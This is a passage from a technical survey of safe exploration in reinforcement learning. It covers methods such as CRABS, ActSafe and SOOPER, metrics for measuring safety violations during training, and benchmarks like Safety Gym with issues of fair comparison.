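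CRABS encourages the certified region to grow by penalising a new certificate wherever its value is lower than the previous one's. In a task where a cart carries an upright pole, the region grew steadily as the model became more confident. Dyna-SAuR relies mainly on random variation in the agent's actions to expand its certain set. This was enough on CartPole, where the agent eventually reached a goal far from its starting data. On the walker, the set grew less and the reward levelled off. Eisele and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not expand the set efficiently in high-dimensional problems, and suggest having the agent seek out informative data.

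Such a search is the central idea of As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ActSafe*. For a fixed number of episodes, their agent ignores the task's reward and looks for the safe policy that will encounter the most uncertainty:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f}\,J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

Here $\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, and $f$ ranges over all dynamics consistent with the data. After this phase, the agent pursues reward under the same constraint. ActSafe vetoes whole policies before an episode starts, whereas SOOPER vetoes actions during it. Vetoing whole policies avoids the problem with repeated risks, because the expected cost of a policy that overtakes 25 times includes all 25 manoeuvres.

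As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that the final policy is close to the best one the agent can reach by enlarging its region. The assumptions resemble SOOPER's, with a set of safe starting policies in place of the fallback policy. But the theorem requires a very large number of exploration episodes. This number grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many episodes.

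In experiments by As and colleagues, ten episodes of exploration were enough for ActSafe on a pendulum and a cart with a pole. The models were Gaussian processes, statistical models that give an explicit formula for their uncertainty. ActSafe incurred no safety cost while learning. A version that trusted the model's average prediction violated the constraint, as did an exploration method without safety constraints. ActSafe earned less reward than both because of its caution.

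They also tested a version with neural networks on Safety Gym tasks with camera images. After an initial period of data collection, this version incurred much lower costs than LAMBDA, the earlier agent that uses optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of cost, but earned slightly less reward. In harder tasks, where the agent received a reward only at the goal, exploring first worked much better than pursuing the reward from the start.

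Wendl and colleagues object that exploring without reward wastes effort on behaviour unrelated to the task. The guarantee for ActSafe also allows arbitrarily poor performance until the exploration phase is over. SOOPER combines the two phases by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, so the learner maximises the sum of

$$\tilde r(s,a)+\lambda\lVert\sigma(s,a)\rVert$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward, including the payment at an early ending. Some methods that train on imagined data subtract a similar term to keep the agent in familiar territory. SOOPER can afford to add it because the switching rule counts the same uncertainty as a cost. The robot has a reason to drive to the foot of the ramp, and the fallback policy takes over if it goes too far.

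A second theorem bounds the total reward that the agent loses while it learns. Under the same assumptions, and if the best permitted policy stays strictly below the budget, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_n)\big)\le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\big)$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best permitted policy, $\pi_n$ is the behaviour in episode $n$, and $\Gamma$ measures how much the agent could still learn about the dynamics from its data. If $\Gamma$ were constant, the average loss per episode would halve with every fourfold increase in the number of episodes. But $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the bound shows that the average loss shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$. This is true for very smooth dynamics but not for every kind the theorem covers.

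On a task in which the agent swings up a pole, the agent explored too little when the bonus was small and was distracted from the reward when it was large. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) replaces the bonus with a constraint that the agent must encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty in each episode. If the policy with the highest expected reward already meets this constraint, the agent follows it.

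### What the guarantees rest on

None of these methods can start from nothing. As Vignola and colleagues put it, safe exploration without prior knowledge is ill-posed, since nobody can certify any policy as safe without assuming something about the dynamics. The experiments provided this knowledge in different ways:

| Method | Knowledge at the start | Source in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| CRABS | A safe policy | A training run with SAC |
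| Dyna-SAuR | 30,000 recorded steps for CartPole, 4 million for the walker | Existing controllers, with random actions mixed in and no safety constraints |
| SOOPER | A fallback policy | A simulator with inaccurate physics, or recorded data |
| ActSafe with camera images | 200,000 steps | An initial period in which violations carried no penalty |

Gathering some of this knowledge may have caused violations that the reported totals leave out. To obtain the safe policy for CRABS, Luo and Ma trained an SAC agent without safeguards for 100,000 steps, checked its policy every 10,000 steps, and kept the first one that was safe. The walker's 4 million steps are as many as Dyna-SAuR collects in 100 training cycles. Eisele and colleagues gave the competing agents the same number of steps before counting failures, which makes the comparison fairer, but collecting the data may still have caused failures.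 How to count starting data is a general problem in comparing safe exploration methods.

For a real robot, the most promising sources of a fallback policy are simulators and records of ordinary operation. Wendl and colleagues trained one fallback policy for their car on about ten minutes of real driving, collected with a policy from a simulator. SOOPER improved on this fallback policy and again kept to the budget.

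The methods also need a calibrated model, and the practical versions only approximate one. CRABS uses the mean prediction of each of five neural networks as a possible next state. Such a model is almost never strictly calibrated, because the true next state would have to match one of the five predictions exactly. The method still works if the predictions are spread widely enough that any action safe under all five is also safe in reality. If all five networks overestimate how well the brakes work, CRABS can certify a state as safe when the car cannot stop from it.

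Gaussian processes can be proven to be calibrated, but the proof requires the designer to know an upper limit on the complexity of the true dynamics. If the designer sets this limit too low, the model's predicted ranges are too narrow and the safety theorem no longer applies.

Checking every plausible model is also usually impossible. Vignola and colleagues point out that earlier methods replace this step with heuristics and so lose their guarantees. Their method draws a finite number of random models and requires the policy to be safe in all of them. The proof requires at least one of these models to be close to the true one. With four state variables and moderate values for the other quantities in their formula, a random model is close enough about twice in a billion draws, so 95% confidence of drawing one would take about 1.5 billion models. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer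 are enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover such small samples.

Eisele and colleagues tested whether their model was accurate where the filter classed its predictions as certain. For five successive models from one CartPole run, they compared predictions with the simulator on two grids of 6,561 states, trying 32 actions in each state. Every prediction in the certain set had an error below 0.01. The set was much smaller than the region where the model was accurate, so the filter was stricter than necessary. This is good evidence for CartPole, although the grids covered only two slices of a four-dimensional space and the test covered only one-step predictions. They could run the test because a simulator can be placed in any state, including dangerous ones. Running it on a real robot would require putting the robot in those states.

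## How safety during training is measured

In one experiment, LAMBDA was slightly less safe per step than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier but far safer over the whole of training, so which agent explored more safely depends on the metric. Researchers use more than a dozen metrics, and none of them captures every aspect of safety.

### Totals and rates

The simplest metric is cumulative catastrophes, the number of times the agent enters a catastrophic state during training. If $\mathcal C$ is the set of catastrophic states and training lasts $T$ steps, it is

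$$N=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[s_t\in\mathcal C \text{ and } s_{t-1}\notin\mathcal C\big]$$

The total number of safety violations during training is a suitable measure when harm is irreversible, because later good behaviour never lowers it. But the total grows with the length of training, so a run stopped after a day looks safer than the same run stopped after a week. A light touch also counts as much as a crash.

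The cost rate divides the total cost by the number of steps:

$$\rho=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t$$

Ray, Achiam and Amodei recommend this metric in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, but call it a potentially controversial choice. They want a measure that covers everything the agent did in training, not only its behaviour in separate tests. The cost rate is also easy to compare with a budget. If the average episode lasts $T_{\text{ep}}$ steps, the average cost per training episode is within budget $d$ when $\rho\,T_{\text{ep}}\le d$.

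Ray and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over a very long run can obscure early harm. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 unsafe steps in its first 100,000 and none afterwards. Its cost rate is 0.1 after 100,000 steps and 0.001 after ten million, although the harm is the same. Their main argument, that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events, therefore holds only for runs of equal length.

Some benchmarks report costs relative to a baseline. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) divides each method's cost rate by that of TRPO, the unconstrained method that CPO extends. This makes results easier to average across tasks, but a relative rate of 0.25 could mean one unsafe step in 40 on one task and one in 4,000 on another.

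### Safe at the end, unsafe on the way

Many studies report the episodic cost of the final policy. They run $m$ test episodes after training and average the total costs $C_i$:

$$\hat J_c=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}C_i$$

A designer needs this figure before deploying the policy, but it leaves out the harm done during training. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) followed four model-free methods through training on a task where a humanoid robot must obey a speed limit. All four finished within the budget, but three had exceeded it during training. For one of these, P3O, the average excess was larger than the budget itself.

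To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues average the excess over the budget during training and divide it by the budget. If $\hat C(t)$ is the cost per episode after $t$ steps, their cumulative violation is

$$\frac{1}{d\,T}\int_0^T\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt$$

With a budget of 25, one agent might have a cost of exactly 25 in every episode, while another alternates between 0 and 50. If the episodes are equally long, both agents have the same cost rate, a weakness of the measure that Ray and colleagues concede. The cumulative violation is 0 for the steady agent and 0.5 for the alternating one.

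However, this metric ignores all costs within the budget. Ray and colleagues prefer to count every cost, because equal sums of cost typically mean equal risk. Their metric is better when each unit of cost is a collision with a person.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports both the share of training episodes that exceed the budget and the average excess in those episodes. *CSPO* also measures how many rounds of training an agent needs to get back within its budget and how much reward it keeps in the meantime. But it measures the frequency of violations only after the first 30% of training, which is reasonable for studying how an agent oscillates around its limit but leaves out the period when the agent knows least. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, found that their model-free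 agents had an initial burst of violations, which they consider inevitable without further assumptions about the environment. A count that starts after 30% of training could miss such a burst.

### The worst episodes

The largest episodic cost in training, $\max_n C_n$, shows whether any episode was very unsafe. It tends to rise with the number of episodes, so comparisons are fair only between runs with similar numbers of them.

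Measured safety also depends on whether $C_n$ is the cost of one episode or an average over several. Wendl and colleagues report the largest cost recorded during training for SOOPER, but they estimate each cost from a batch of 128 episodes. If 127 episodes have zero cost and one has a cost of 640, the batch average is only 5. Vignola and colleagues point out that such an average only estimates the expected cost, since finding the exact value would take infinitely many episodes.

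Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the average and the maximum. It is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha=\min_z\Big\{z+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\big[\max(C-z,0)\big]\Big\}$$

The best $z$ is the cost that separates the worst episodes from the rest. With $\alpha=0.05$ and 100 episodes, CVaR is the average cost of the five highest-cost episodes. These episodes are worth examining because a policy with a low expected cost may occasionally produce an episode with a very high cost (*SHAPO*, 2026). But CVaR is of little help with catastrophes much rarer than $\alpha$. If one episode in 10,000 ends in a catastrophe with a cost of 1 and the others have no cost, CVaR at 5% is only 0.002.

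### Two agents with the same total cost

Suppose two agents each train for 100 episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step and a budget of 25 per episode. Agent A crosses the corner of a hazardous area ten times per episode, at regular intervals, and leaves after one step each time. Agent B is safe in 95 episodes, but in each of the other five it stays in the area for 200 consecutive steps.

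| Metric | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average cost per episode | 10 | 10 |
| Entries into the area | 1,000 | 5 |
| Episodes over budget | 0 | 5 |
| Largest cost of one episode | 10 | 200 |
| CVaR at 5% | 10 | 200 |
| Highest share of unsafe steps in any 1,000 consecutive steps | 1% | 20% |
| Longest breach in an episode, averaged over all episodes | 1 step | 10 steps |

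The first three metrics do not distinguish the agents. Agent B looks 200 times safer by the number of entries, while agent A looks safer by all the remaining metrics.

The right measure depends on how the harm happens. Agent A is far more dangerous if the area is a pavement where it may hit someone each time it enters, but its brief visits may be harmless if the area is a hot room that damages a robot after a minute. The cost of the final policy also depends on when the bad episodes happen. If agent B's five bad episodes all came early, a test after training would give it a cost of 0 and agent A a cost of 10.

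*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines PeakRisk as the highest violation rate in any such window. The paper studies environments that change during training, and it also measures violations in the first 1,000 steps after a change and between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after it. An agent that adapts should have a lower rate in the second period. Another change may happen within either period, so the figures don't always describe recovery from a single change.

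### Consecutive unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed a metric for the length of breaches, Expected Maximum Consecutive Cost steps (EMCC). The basic calculation has three steps:

1. Mark every step of an episode as safe or unsafe.
2. Find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in the episode.
3. Average these longest runs over many episodes.

If an episode's costs are 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, it has six unsafe steps in runs of two, three and one, so it contributes 3 to the average. For $n$ episodes with longest runs $L_1,\dots,L_n$, the estimate is

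$$\text{EMCC}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i$$

Eckel and colleagues split training into thirds and report a value for each, so readers can tell an agent that has long breaches only early in training from one that still has them at the end.

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two algorithms. In SafetyPointCircle1, a Safety-Gymnasium task, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier was unsafe about twice as often as TRPO with a multiplier, with cost rates of 0.33 and 0.17. But SAC's longest breaches were shorter on average in every third of training.

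The experiment used only three seeds, meaning three training runs with different random numbers. Across the tasks and methods that Tomilin and colleagues tested, the 95% confidence interval extended about 40% either side of the average with three seeds and 22% with five. Intervals extending 40% either side of 0.33 and 0.17 would overlap. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. These figures come from other tasks, but they suggest treating the reversal as an illustration of the metric rather than as an established fact about the two algorithms.

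Eckel and colleagues also built Circle2D, a task that runs quickly, so that designers can test how safely an algorithm explores while they are still developing it.

EMCC depends only on the longest breach in each episode, not on how many there are. Because it is an average over episodes, a single 200-step breach in 100 otherwise safe episodes gives an EMCC of 2, the same as a two-step breach in every episode. If a robot leaves the unsafe area for one step during a long breach, the breach counts as two shorter ones. EMCC also depends on the length of a step, because a five-second breach lasts 50 steps at ten actions a second and 300 at sixty.

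### How severe a violation is

Most of these metrics treat every violation as equally bad. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, gives the example of a 200-newton limit on contact force, under which peaks of 201 and 500 newtons count as equal violations. The benchmark therefore adds a severity index, which scores each attempt by its worst violation and gives safe attempts zero. Averaging these scores mixes frequency with severity, so an index of 0.1 could mean that a fifth of attempts were unsafe with an average severity of 0.5, or that half were unsafe with an average severity of 0.2.

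*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) measures severity at every step. In CartPole, it averages how far the pole's angle $\theta_t$ exceeds a margin of 7 degrees:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max\big(0,\,|\theta_t|-7^\circ\big)$$

A pole that leans one degree too far for 100 steps gets the same score as one that leans ten degrees too far for ten steps, even though the second situation is more dangerous if the pole is about to fall.

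### Safety and reward together

An agent can avoid violations by doing nothing, as when a robot stalls before picking up a cup and so cannot drop it. In the humanoid task, FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods to stay within its budget throughout training, but it barely learned the task. To account for this problem, *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, also reports how many of the situations covered by a safety rule the robot reached.

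Another remedy is to plot return against cumulative violations, as Thomas and colleagues did for SMBPO. For each point $t$ in training, the curve shows

$$\big(N(t),\,J_r(\pi_t)\big)$$

where $N(t)$ is the number of violations so far and $J_r(\pi_t)$ is the current policy's return. At any given number of violations, the agent with the higher curve has learned more. The plot doesn't show how long the agent took, so two agents can have the same curve even if one needed a hundred times as many steps. It also inherits the flaws of whatever count is on the horizontal axis: plotted by unsafe steps, agents A and B could end at the same point.

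The curves often cross. Ray and colleagues say that one agent dominates another if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. They apply this only to agents that satisfy the constraint and have trained for the same number of steps. If neither agent dominates, *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares the agents' ratios of reward to cost. The ratio can favour an agent that earns little reward. A reward of 1 at a cost of 0.1 gives a ratio of 10, while a reward of 100 at a cost of 20 gives 5. The ratio is undefined when the cost is zero.

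*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) instead counts the training episodes in which the agent reaches its goal without breaking a constraint, so an agent that never moves scores zero. However, an agent with 500 safe successes and ten catastrophes scores higher than one with 400 safe successes and no catastrophes, so harm needs to be measured separately.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* groups its results by return and compares methods only within each group. This prevents an agent from looking safer merely because it achieves a lower return, but the comparison works only where the methods reach similar returns.

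### When episodes end early

In many environments an episode ends when the robot falls or enters a catastrophic state, so counting unsafe steps per episode can make an agent that fails early look safe. Suppose one agent falls after 50 steps on average and has two unsafe steps per episode, while another lasts 1,000 steps and has ten. The first has fewer unsafe steps per episode, but its cost rate (the share of steps that are unsafe) is 4%, compared with 1% for the second.

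The first agent appears to be well within a cost budget of 25 per episode. But if it learns to stay upright for 1,000 steps and its cost rate doesn't change, it will have 40 unsafe steps per episode and exceed the budget, even though its behaviour at each step is no more dangerous.

Averaging over episodes can cause a similar error. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) distinguishes the episodic cost rate, which is the fraction of an episode's steps that are unsafe, from the total cost rate, which is the same fraction over all of training. If an agent has nine episodes of ten steps, each with one unsafe step, and one safe episode of 910 steps, its episodic cost rates average 9%, but its total cost rate is 0.9%.

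If a violation ends the episode, no episode can have more than one. The total number of violations then depends on whether the researchers fix the number of episodes or the number of steps. An agent that crashes every 50 steps and one that crashes every 1,000 steps both have 1,000 crashes in 1,000 episodes. In a million steps, the first has 20,000 crashes and the second has 1,000. EMCC cannot exceed one in such an environment, so it can't measure how long breaches last. Reports of violations should therefore include the number of steps, the number of episodes and the rule for ending an episode.

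### What a count of zero shows

Suppose a fixed policy completes $n$ independent episodes without a catastrophe. If the true risk per episode is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the risk is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes $n$ episodes without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence limit on its risk of catastrophe per episode is about $3/n$, where the 3 is $\ln 20$ (about 2.996) rounded up. After 1,000 clean episodes, the risk could still be about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below one in a million would take about three million clean episodes. *SafeVLA-Bench* instead uses the Wilson interval, which has an upper limit of 0.38% for 1,000 clean episodes.

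The bound holds only if the test episodes resemble those the policy will face later. A thousand accident-free drives in dry weather don't bound the risk on ice. The episodes must also be independent, so 1,000 starts from nearly the same position provide less evidence than 1,000 varied ones.

During training the policy keeps changing, which weakens the conclusion further. If the risk in episode $i$ is $p_i$, the chance of a clean record is

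$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)\;\le\; e^{-(p_1+\dots+p_n)}$$

This chance is at least 5% only if the risks add up to at most about 3. A clean record therefore limits the average risk over training to about $3/n$, but it doesn't limit the risk of the latest policy. If 999 policies were perfectly safe and the last update produced one that crashes half the time, the record would still be clean in half of all runs. Updates can change a policy this abruptly, as they did in Saunders and colleagues' Pong agent. To measure the final policy's risk, researchers have to stop updating it and run new test episodes.

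Supporting a claim about an algorithm, rather than about one policy, requires many training runs. Episodes from the same run share a starting network and a history of updates, so each run counts as one observation for this purpose. Three runs without a catastrophe are compatible with a 63% chance of a catastrophe in the next run, and ten are compatible with a 26% chance.

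## Benchmarks and fair comparison between methods

A count of violations means little unless the reader knows what the environment treats as a violation and what happens after one. In some benchmarks, the violation is that the agent drowns, which ends the episode, while in the most widely used ones, a robot commits a violation by driving over a circle on the floor and the episode continues.

### What a violation stands for

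AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017) is a set of small grids that each isolate one safety problem. The agent sees a reward, while a hidden performance function measures whether it has done the task safely. Ray and colleagues point out that only one of the grids, Island Navigation, tests safe exploration. It resembles the earlier grid with water. Entering the water ends the episode, so a violation represents an irreversible accident. But the grid is tiny and never changes, so an agent can memorise which squares are dangerous.

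Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym to provide harder tests. It has three robots: a point that turns and drives, a car with two driven wheels, and a four-legged robot called Doggo with 12 controls. Each robot can have one of three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons or pushing a box. Every combination comes in one version without dangers and two with them. The dangers include hazards (circles on the floor), fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The software rearranges the objects at the start of every episode, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route.

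*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended this suite with more robots, realistic camera images, speed limits and tasks for several agents. In one task, a pair of robot hands throws and catches a ball, and one finger joint that can bend 20 degrees either way must stay within 10 degrees. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints leave out much of what matters for safety around people, and that results may not transfer to real machines.

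GUARD, by Zhao and colleagues, adds drones, robot arms, and tasks such as chasing and defending. Its dangers differ in whether the robot can pass through them and whether they move.

The Real-World RL suite, by Dulac-Arnold et al., adds the difficulties of physical machines to standard simulated robots, such as delays, noisy sensors and parts whose properties change. A violation in this suite usually means the machine has exceeded a physical limit. For example, in the swing-up task that Wendl and colleagues used, the cart must stay within a marked stretch of track while it swings a pole upright.

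### One Safety Gym task in detail

In the Goal task, the point robot drives to a green circle, which then moves to a random new place. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page *Goal*, the easier of the two versions with dangers has eight hazards and one vase, which the robot may hit without penalty. The robot has no map. A simulated lidar measures how close objects are in each of 16 directions, with separate readings for the goal, the hazards and the vase, so the robot receives 48 numbers plus measurements of its own motion. The lidar has a range of 3 metres in an arena about 3 metres wide, so the robot can sense a hazard well before reaching it.

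At each step, the robot earns

$$r_t=\beta\,(D_{t-1}-D_t)$$

where $D_t$ is its distance from the goal and $\beta$ is a constant. It also earns a bonus for reaching the goal. Over a whole trip, the distance rewards add up to $\beta$ times the starting distance whichever route the robot takes, because a step away from the goal loses exactly what the step back regains. A detour around a hazard therefore costs the robot only time.

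Each step the robot spends inside a hazard adds a cost of 1 and has no other effect. Hazards are circles that the robot can drive into and out of, and every episode lasts 1,000 steps. The usual budget is a cost of 25 per episode, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. Ray and colleagues chose this budget for their experiments, and the environment doesn't set one.

Suppose a trip takes 50 steps in a straight line, 12 of them inside a hazard, or 60 steps by a detour. Three agents could then do as follows in one episode:

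| Route | Goals reached | Unsafe steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always straight | 20 | 240 |
| Always the detour | 16 | 0 |
| Straight twice, otherwise the detour | 17 | 24 |

The third agent is the best of the three under the task's rules because it reaches the most goals within the budget, even though it drives through a hazard twice per episode. If the hazard were a cliff, only the agent that always takes the detour would survive.

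In announcing *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. But an agent in the benchmark task usually learns to avoid hazards by driving into them. An agent that uses its full cost budget over the standard ten million training steps spends 250,000 of them in hazards and still meets the constraint on average. A low cost is evidence that a method can limit frequent, reversible harm, but not that it would avoid a catastrophe that can happen only once.

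An average cost within the budget can also hide how often the agent is unsafe. On the harder version of this task, Wagner and colleagues' method had an average cost of 18, well under the budget of 25. Yet about a third of its episodes contained a violation, and those episodes averaged about 56 unsafe steps. Wagner and colleagues argue that using a positive budget confuses the definition of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. They recommend a budget of zero where any violation would be a disaster.

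### Results from 2019 to 2026

Ray and colleagues tested five model-free methods on all 18 Safety Gym environments with dangers, with three runs for each. They scaled the results so that PPO, which ignored the cost, scores 1 on every measure:

| Method | Return | Excess over budget | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
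| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The methods with a multiplier came close to meeting the budget but lost at least two thirds of the return. On the Doggo tasks, PPO with a multiplier had an average return of zero, although plain PPO had learned to walk and do the tasks.

CPO exceeded the budget in almost every environment, which contradicts the earlier results of Achiam and colleagues. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors, which matter more in these harder environments. They also left out the learned failure predictor that Achiam and colleagues used in most of their tests.

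By 2023, speed limits had proved much easier to satisfy than obstacle-avoidance constraints. Ji and colleagues found that adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% on Safety-Gymnasium's six speed-limit tasks. PPO with a multiplier met the cost limit of 25 on 14 of 20 navigation tasks, while TRPO with a multiplier and CPO each met it on eight.

Ji and colleagues also compared different implementations of the same algorithm. On a task where a humanoid must obey a speed limit, their implementation of CPO earned 71% of plain PPO's reward, while two others earned 36% and 5%. All three stayed within the safety budget. A reported advantage over CPO may therefore reflect the quality of the CPO implementation used in the comparison.

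In a comparison published in December 2025, Wagner and colleagues found that none of eleven model-free methods solved the hardest navigation tasks. On the harder Goal task with the point robot, the safest method, C-TRPO, completed 88% of its episodes without a violation, but its average reward was negative. CUP earned the most reward, but only 15% of its episodes were free of violations.

Wendl and colleagues' 2026 results look better than Wagner and colleagues', but the two can't be ranked against each other because Wendl and colleagues used an easier test. They chose the version of the Goal task with fewer hazards and started from a cautious policy trained on two million recorded steps. SOOPER then kept its average cost within the budget throughout training and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with. Wagner and colleagues' agents learned from scratch and aimed for zero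 cost.

These studies also leave the comparison between model-based and model-free methods largely open. Wagner and colleagues tested only model-free methods, and Zhao and colleagues did the same, reasoning that such methods rely on fewer assumptions. Wendl and colleagues used the same model-based architecture for every method they compared.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Zhao and colleagues run a controlled comparison within one family of methods. Every algorithm in GUARD builds on TRPO and uses the same network size and training procedure, so differences in the results should come from the safety mechanism. Comparing a model-based method with a model-free one is harder because they use different inputs.

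The number of environment steps is the easiest condition to control. Some studies train all agents for the same number of steps, while others stop each method when it has converged, which gives the faster learner fewer chances to fail. Someone who has to train one robot to a given standard cares about the total number of failures at convergence, but measuring how safely an agent explores requires comparing failure rates at the same stage of learning.

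Agents can also differ in what they know about forbidden states. SMBPO can check predicted states for danger, while a model-free agent may learn of a catastrophe only by causing one. Researchers could narrow this gap by labelling states in advance with the designer's function and training a safety critic on them, much as Bharadhwaj and colleagues did with 1,000 labelled examples. The agents should also receive the same observations, because some observations, such as the object positions in Liu and colleagues' tests, make prediction easier.

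Starting data can differ in quality as well as quantity. Eisele and colleagues gave all their agents the same number of starting steps, but two couldn't learn from recordings and had to take those steps themselves. The recorded CartPole data came from a standard controller that keeps the pole balanced, which these two agents didn't have.

Wendl and colleagues' main comparison is cleaner because every method starts from the same policy. But only SOOPER and an earlier method, SAILR, keep that policy as a fallback, while the others can overwrite it as they learn.

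Human labels are another input. If only one method has a blocker trained on these labels, the comparison measures the value of the overseer's time as well as that of the model. Researchers can avoid this by giving both methods a blocker trained on the same number of labels, as Prakash and colleagues did in one comparison.

Model-based methods often need far more computation, though not always. Eisele and colleagues report these training times per run, in hours:

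| Method | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Dyna-SAuR | 8 | 24 |
| Infoprop-Dyna (model-based, no safety mechanism) | 14 | 17 |
| DH-RL (model-free safety filter) | 7 | 10 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 3 | 26 |

The difference in computation alone is unlikely to explain why Dyna-SAuR had fewer failures here. Where that difference is larger, a model-free method that stores its experience could use the extra time to train more often on each real step.

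Tuning is the hardest condition to check. Eisele and colleagues used standard settings for the competing methods but had to choose new settings for their own method, Dyna-SAuR. The final experiments with Dyna-SAuR and its variants took 1,280 of the project's 9,791 GPU-hours, a total that also covers development and the competing methods. The published failure totals leave out failures during development. Those failures did no harm in a simulator, but anyone tuning a method on a real robot would have to count them.

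### What each method starts with

The hybrid methods described so far differ widely in their prior knowledge:

| Method | Source of knowledge about danger | Starting data or policy | Human labels | Could the starting data include violations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, then REINFORCE, with a blocker | A person's blocking decisions | 50 random episodes | Up to 1,000 steps | Yes |
| MBHI | A person's labels | 100,000 random steps | 3 to 5 hours | Yes |
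| ReQueST in the 3D arena | A person's ratings of imagined clips | 160 hours of human play | 10 hours | Yes |
| Safety answers and preferences in the car-racing game | A person's answers about pairs of clips | 600 hand-driven episodes | 500 pairs, about 66 minutes | Yes, some deliberate |
| SMBPO | The designer's function, applied to real and predicted states | Random steps | None | Yes |
| LAMBDA | Measured costs | No safe policy | None | Not applicable |
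| *SafeDojo* | Collisions in a simulator | Collision-free demonstrations and 1,500 simulated trajectories per four tasks | None beyond the demonstrations | Yes, simulated |
| CRABS | The designer's function | A safe policy | None | Yes, in training that policy |
| Dyna-SAuR | The designer's definition of failure | 30,000 or 4 million steps | None | Yes |
| SOOPER | Measured costs | A cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data | None | Yes, but simulated ones do no harm |

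Prakash et al. and Rahtz et al. counted violations during this starting phase, but the totals for CRABS, Dyna-SAuR and the car-racing method exclude them, so a total of zero violations doesn't mean the same thing in every study.

### Five failures or 205

Which method is safer can depend on whether the comparison counts failures in the data a method starts with. Suppose a model-based method starts with a dataset that contains 200 failures, then has five more while it trains on a real robot. A model-free method starts with no data and has 120 failures during training. The model-free method has 24 times as many failures during training, but fewer in total (120 rather than 205).

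The right total depends on where the data came from. If someone crashed the robot 200 times to create the dataset, those crashes are part of the cost of the method. If the dataset consists of accident records from years of ordinary operation, using it causes no further harm, and five is the right number for someone deciding what to do next. The cost of a purpose-made dataset also shrinks if several projects share it. With $k$ projects, each is responsible for

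$$\frac{200}{k}+5$$

failures. That is 105 for two projects, already fewer than 120, and 25 for ten.

These totals don't show how much the model itself contributed. To measure that, the model-free method would have to train on the same dataset. Suppose it then has 30 failures instead of 120, while the model-based method has 5. The dataset has prevented 90 failures, and switching to the model-based method prevents another 25. Comparing 5 with 120 directly would attribute all 115 prevented failures to the model.

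A study should report failures in the starting data separately from failures during training, and state how that data was obtained. Readers can then combine the two counts in whatever way fits their situation.

### Foresight or fewer steps

There are two ways to read the evidence that model-based methods have fewer violations. The model may let the agent foresee danger and avoid it. Alternatively, the agent may simply need fewer steps and start with more knowledge. Writing $N$ for violations, $T$ for steps and $\rho$ for violations per step, the advantage of a model-based method is

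$$\frac{N_{\text{free}}}{N_{\text{model}}}=\frac{T_{\text{free}}}{T_{\text{model}}}\times\frac{\rho_{\text{free}}}{\rho_{\text{model}}}$$

The first factor measures how much faster the model-based agent learns. Foresight should raise the second factor, but so would better starting data. LAMBDA and Jayant and Bhatnagar's agent both had a second factor below 1 when compared with PPO with a multiplier, so their whole advantage came from shorter training.

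That doesn't quite prove that foresight was useless, because a short run consists mostly of the early, riskier steps. A fairer test would compare the two agents' violations per step at equal return.

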